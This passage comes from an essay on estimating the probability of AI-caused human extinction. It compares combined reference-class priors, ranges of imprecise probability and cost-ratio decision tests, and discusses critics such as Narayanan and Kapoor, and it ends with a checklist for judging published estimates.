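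The calculation about track records assumes that the two forecasters answer different questions, so chance differences between the questions hide the difference between the forecasters. If they answered the same questions, a rough calculation suggests that about 100,000 would be enough to tell them apart under the logarithmic score, or about 1,000 if every question were about an event with less than a 1% chance. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that such errors are undetectable is therefore too strong, but it holds in practice for now because no forecaster has a record of 1,000 resolved questions about rare AI disasters.

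Numbers get false authority from how people publish them. Narayanan and Kapoor want forecasters to explain their method and evidence clearly, but don't ask them to stop publishing. A combined prior can provide that explanation, since a reader can see each class and change its weight. It would probably still fall short of what Narayanan and Kapoor think a government needs before it restricts anything.

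The philosopher Carissa Véliz writes in her 2026 book *Prophecy*, quoted in the Irish Times, that predictions are "all over the place because we are clueless", so we can learn little about the world from them. She told Lawfare in a podcast that people turn to numbers when they don't trust each other, and forget that people came up with the numbers.

Some of the spread comes from comparing answers to different questions, since the Irish Times puts a 30.5% chance that AI kills most of humanity by 2200 next to the 0.38% chance of extinction by 2100. Véliz also thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth, but it is hard to see how she can tell if we are clueless.

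She also worries that frightening forecasts make people panic or hand power to whoever promises safety. Even an accurate forecast could do this. The same worry applies to pandemic warnings, yet few people conclude that epidemiologists should withhold their estimates.

### What not knowing implies

If forecasts of AI risk are unreliable, low ones are unreliable too. Aryeh Englander, commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay in the AI Snake Oil newsletter, asks how they can then be confident that restricting AI is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. They recommend policies that help even if the danger is negligible. Englander would also want those policies to help if the danger is high.

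Narayanan and Kapoor do have a rough number in mind. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. They remark that 15% is about a thousand times higher than a figure they would call techno-optimistic, so their figure would be around 0.015%. That is well below all the combined priors in the five-class example and would need the same kind of justification.

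They answer that the burden of proof is on whoever wants to restrict people's freedom, so they examine only the reasons forecasts might be too high. This is a reasonable rule for deciding who has to justify a law, but it can't show that the risk is low, just as an acquittal doesn't show that the defendant is innocent.

Scott Alexander, in the Astral Codex Ten blog post *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, uses the term "safe uncertainty fallacy" for the step from "nobody knows" to "it will probably be fine". He was criticising the economist Tyler Cowen, who had argued that all the specific outcomes people imagine for AI are distant possibilities. Alexander put the chance of AI catastrophe at 33%, so he expected things to go well, but he said the argument would be bad even if they did.

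A government also can't avoid acting on some view of the probability. Suppose a precaution costs *C* and would prevent a catastrophe that would cause a loss *L*. If the catastrophe has probability *p*, the precaution pays when

$$\frac{C}{L} < p$$

A government that turns down a precaution costing 1% of the loss is acting as if the probability of catastrophe were below 1%, whether or not anyone has written down a number.

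There is a legitimate way out, which is to deny that the precaution works. If it removes only a fraction *e* of the risk, the condition becomes

$$\frac{C}{e\,L} < p$$

and if it makes things worse, no probability can justify it. Narayanan and Kapoor say this about restricting AI development. It is a claim about the effect of a policy, and it needs evidence of its own. Malcolm Sharpe, another commenter on the essay, thinks this is where the whole approach breaks down. We can estimate the risk from an asteroid if nobody tries to deflect it, but AI companies make their systems more controllable as part of making them useful, so there is no clear "do nothing" case to measure a policy against. He concludes that probabilities of AI catastrophe are useless. It seems more accurate to say that they are incomplete, since the second formula needs *e* as well as *p*.

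Ajeya Cotra, who studies risks from AI and is far more worried than Narayanan and Kapoor, has some sympathy for their rule. In *Science and speculation*, Cotra (2026) compares science to a court, which throws out rumours even when they are informative. She thinks loosening the link between policy and science is more likely to lead to vaccine bans than to careful AI regulation. But she worries that scientific consensus may come too slowly. Svante Arrhenius estimated the warming effect of carbon dioxide in 1896, about eighty years before scientists broadly agreed, and she doubts there will be that much time with AI. She hopes researchers can build a consensus faster by finding evidence strong enough to convince people whatever their priors. If they do, the choice between 0.48% and 14.7% will matter much less. Until then, her view is consistent with someone believing a number that a regulator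 shouldn't yet rely on.

### A set of priors

An analyst who can't defend 2.6% against 0.48% might prefer to report both. Imprecise probability is the formal version of this idea. It represents a person's belief by a set of priors, all of which they consider reasonable, and it doesn't say which of them is more likely to be right. If *S* is the set and *H* is the catastrophe, the report consists of a lower and an upper probability:

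$$\underline{P}(H) = \min_{p \in S}\, p(H), \qquad \overline{P}(H) = \max_{p \in S}\, p(H)$$

When evidence arrives, the analyst updates every prior in the set and takes the lowest and highest results as the new range. A range of 0.48% to 14.7% isn't a confidence interval, so it doesn't mean there is a 90% chance that the right answer lies inside it.

Economists call uncertainty Knightian when people can't express it as a single probability. *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms* suggests that arguments about AI risk are often really about how much of this uncertainty is justified. Two people can agree on every fact about AI and still disagree about whether those facts support a single probability.

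To obtain the set, the analyst varies each choice and keeps the defensible options. In the five-class example, three sets of weights (equal weights and each of the two judges' weights), two pooling rules and two species rates give twelve priors, from 0.48% to 40.8%. An analyst who rejects geometric pooling for rival classes can drop half of them, which leaves a range of 2.6% to 40.8%. Varying the list of classes widens this range again, because the arithmetic prior without the species class is 1.6%.

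If every possible weighting were allowed, the range would run from 0.0054% to 67%, which only repeats the lowest and highest class rates. The analyst therefore still has to judge which weights are reasonable. Someone who finds a single estimate of 2.6% arbitrary may find an upper limit of 40.8% just as arbitrary.

A set of priors can also become less precise as evidence comes in. Suppose an analyst accepts the earlier average risk of 4.5% for the first ten years of superhuman AI, but doesn't know whether there are ten near-misses for each catastrophe or a thousand. Observing one near-miss turns the 4.5% into a range from 0.013% to 8.7%, and observing none turns it into a range from about 0.007% to 2.0%.

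Statisticians call it dilation when a range of probabilities widens as we learn more. Critics of imprecise probability find it odd that this could give someone a reason to avoid free information. Defenders reply that the range reflects a gap in our knowledge, because nobody knows what a near-miss implies about extinction. The defenders seem right about near-misses, since a single figure would have hidden how much depends on the ratio of near-misses to catastrophes. But a widening range is awkward to give someone who has to make a decision.

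### Choosing with a range

A range settles a decision only when every prior in it supports the same choice. Otherwise the analyst needs an extra rule, such as always acting on the highest probability or the lowest. *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms* reads Cowen as saying that our civilisation depends on taking an optimistic view of this kind of uncertainty. But for a precaution that simply prevents a loss, either rule amounts to using one end of the range as the probability.

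Another rule permits any choice that at least one prior supports, but this can waste money. Suppose a government could prevent the catastrophe for 1% of the loss it would cause. The government refuses, which is sensible if the probability is 0.48%. The next year it buys an equally effective precaution for 3% of the loss, which is sensible if the probability is 14.7%. Each decision is permissible on its own, but the government has paid three times what it needed to. Using one probability for both decisions would have avoided this mistake, whichever probability it chose.

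A single number also lets us compare dangers. If another threat has a 3% chance of killing everyone, an estimate of 2.6% for AI makes the two risks roughly equal, but with a range of 0.48% to 14.7% we can't tell which is larger. Harford doubts that even an accurate figure would help much. Planners at a large maker of mainframe computers once forecast the world's demand for computing power, but didn't ask whether people would want it in mainframes or laptops. Similarly, someone could know the right probability of AI catastrophe without knowing which kind of AI system to guard against.

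The single number should be the mean if the purpose is to weigh expected losses. Narayanan and Kapoor note that standard scoring rules reward forecasters for reporting the mean of their uncertainty, although the median may be closer to what people think of as someone's real belief. The mean and median can be far apart, as they are in the high-rate variant, so readers need to know which one the author reported.

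### A decision test

The cost ratio *C*/*L* shows whether the disagreement between priors makes any difference. This table applies two cost ratios to four of the priors from the five-class example, assuming that each precaution would prevent the catastrophe entirely:

| Prior | Probability | Precaution at a cost ratio of 0.1% | Precaution at a cost ratio of 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, geometric pooling | 0.48% | pays | does not pay |
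| Judge B, arithmetic pooling | 2.6% | pays | does not pay |
| Judge A, arithmetic pooling | 4.6% | pays | pays |
| Equal weights, high-rate variant, arithmetic pooling | 14.7% | pays | pays |

If the judges only need to know whether the prior is above 0.1%, they don't need to agree on weights. Assuming the other four classes are weighted equally, the arithmetic prior would fall below 0.1% only if known extinction threats got more than 97% of the weight.

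At 3%, whether the precaution is worth taking depends on the weights. It is worth taking when the species class has more than 28% of the weight, or more than 2.2% in the high-rate variant, assuming the other four classes share the rest equally.

Precautions with a cost ratio between 2% and 17% are worth taking if the chance of extinction is 17%, but not if it is 2%. Choosing between these two estimates doesn't affect decisions about other precautions, since those with a lower ratio are worth taking either way and those with a higher ratio are not worth taking at all. A reader of Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* comments that the two probabilities call for very similar policies, which is true only of precautions outside the 2% to 17% range.

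Evidence can settle whether to take the more expensive precaution even if people disagree about the prior. If the combined likelihood ratio of the evidence about AI is above about 6.4, even the 0.48% prior rises above 3%, and the precaution is worth its cost throughout the range. If the ratio is below about 1/5.6, even the 14.7% prior falls below 3%, and the precaution isn't worth its cost anywhere in the range. The probability used in the test should always be the one updated on the evidence. If people have to pay for the precaution whether or not superhuman AI arrives, that probability should also allow for the chance that it never does.

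The cost ratio is also open to dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that counting all the lives that might ever exist can make the loss so large that reducing the risk always comes first. If we count only the eight billion people alive today and value each life at an invented $1 million, the loss is $8 quadrillion. A $10 billion research programme that removed a thousandth of the risk would then have an effective cost ratio of 0.125%, so it would be worth funding at all four priors in the table. If it removed only one part in 24,000, the ratio would be 3% and the decision would depend on the prior. Nobody can measure a research programme's effect that finely, so uncertainty about *e* may matter more than the argument over reference classes.

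Sometimes people only need to estimate how much an action would reduce the risk. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) says he is far too uncertain to argue for any position on the size of the risk. He still thinks mathematicians should work on it, because cutting the probability by 0.1% would save more than eight million lives in expectation. That figure corresponds to a cut of 0.1 percentage points, and it doesn't depend on the total risk as long as the total is at least that large. A total risk of 0.0054% would be too small to cut by that much. If he had meant a thousandth of a 2.6% risk, the figure would be about 208,000 lives.

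Some precautions are worth their cost without any estimate of AI risk. Narayanan and Kapoor's later essay, *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, accepts expected-value reasoning for biological risks but rejects it for AI extinction. It cites a 2019 report that put adequate pandemic preparedness at $1 to $2 per person per year in most countries, against a possible loss of nearly 5% of the world economy. World output was then about $11,000 per person, so a 5% loss would be about $550 per person. At $2, preparedness pays for itself if it prevents a pandemic with more than a 1 in 275 chance of occurring each year, even ignoring the deaths. If AI makes such pandemics more likely, the case for preparedness is stronger. Restrictions on AI development cost far more and do much less good if the danger is small, so this reasoning can't justify them without an estimate of AI risk.

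### What to publish

For most purposes, reporting one number with its alternatives is better than reporting a number or a range alone. For the five-class example, the estimate could read: "The probability of human extinction within fifty years of the arrival of superhuman AI is 2.6%, before considering evidence about AI itself. This is the arithmetic mean of five equally weighted classes. Without the species class it is 1.6%, and with a species rate of 67% it is 14.7%." The number allows comparisons, and the alternatives show which choices it depends on.

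Valentine warns that careful explanations are usually lost when someone quotes them out of context, and suggests three alternatives to giving one's own figure: describing the risk in words, citing a survey, or declining to give a figure. All three have drawbacks. "Small but serious" might mean 1% or 20%, a survey median isn't the speaker's own view, and declining conveys almost nothing. For a short interview, describing the risk in words may be the least bad option.

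A reader who comes across someone else's combined prior can check six things:

1. Find the outcome, the deadline, and whether the figure assumes that superhuman AI arrives.
2. Look at which classes the author included, which ones they left out, and why. Check for duplicates too.
3. Find out where the weights came from, both between classes and inside them, and whether the author chose them before seeing the rates.
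4. Identify the pooling rule. If it is geometric, check how the author handled rates of zero.
5. Remove each class in turn. If the result collapses, most of the remaining questions should be about that one class.
6. List the evidence that the author has already used, including any that went into the weights, and don't adjust the figure for it again.
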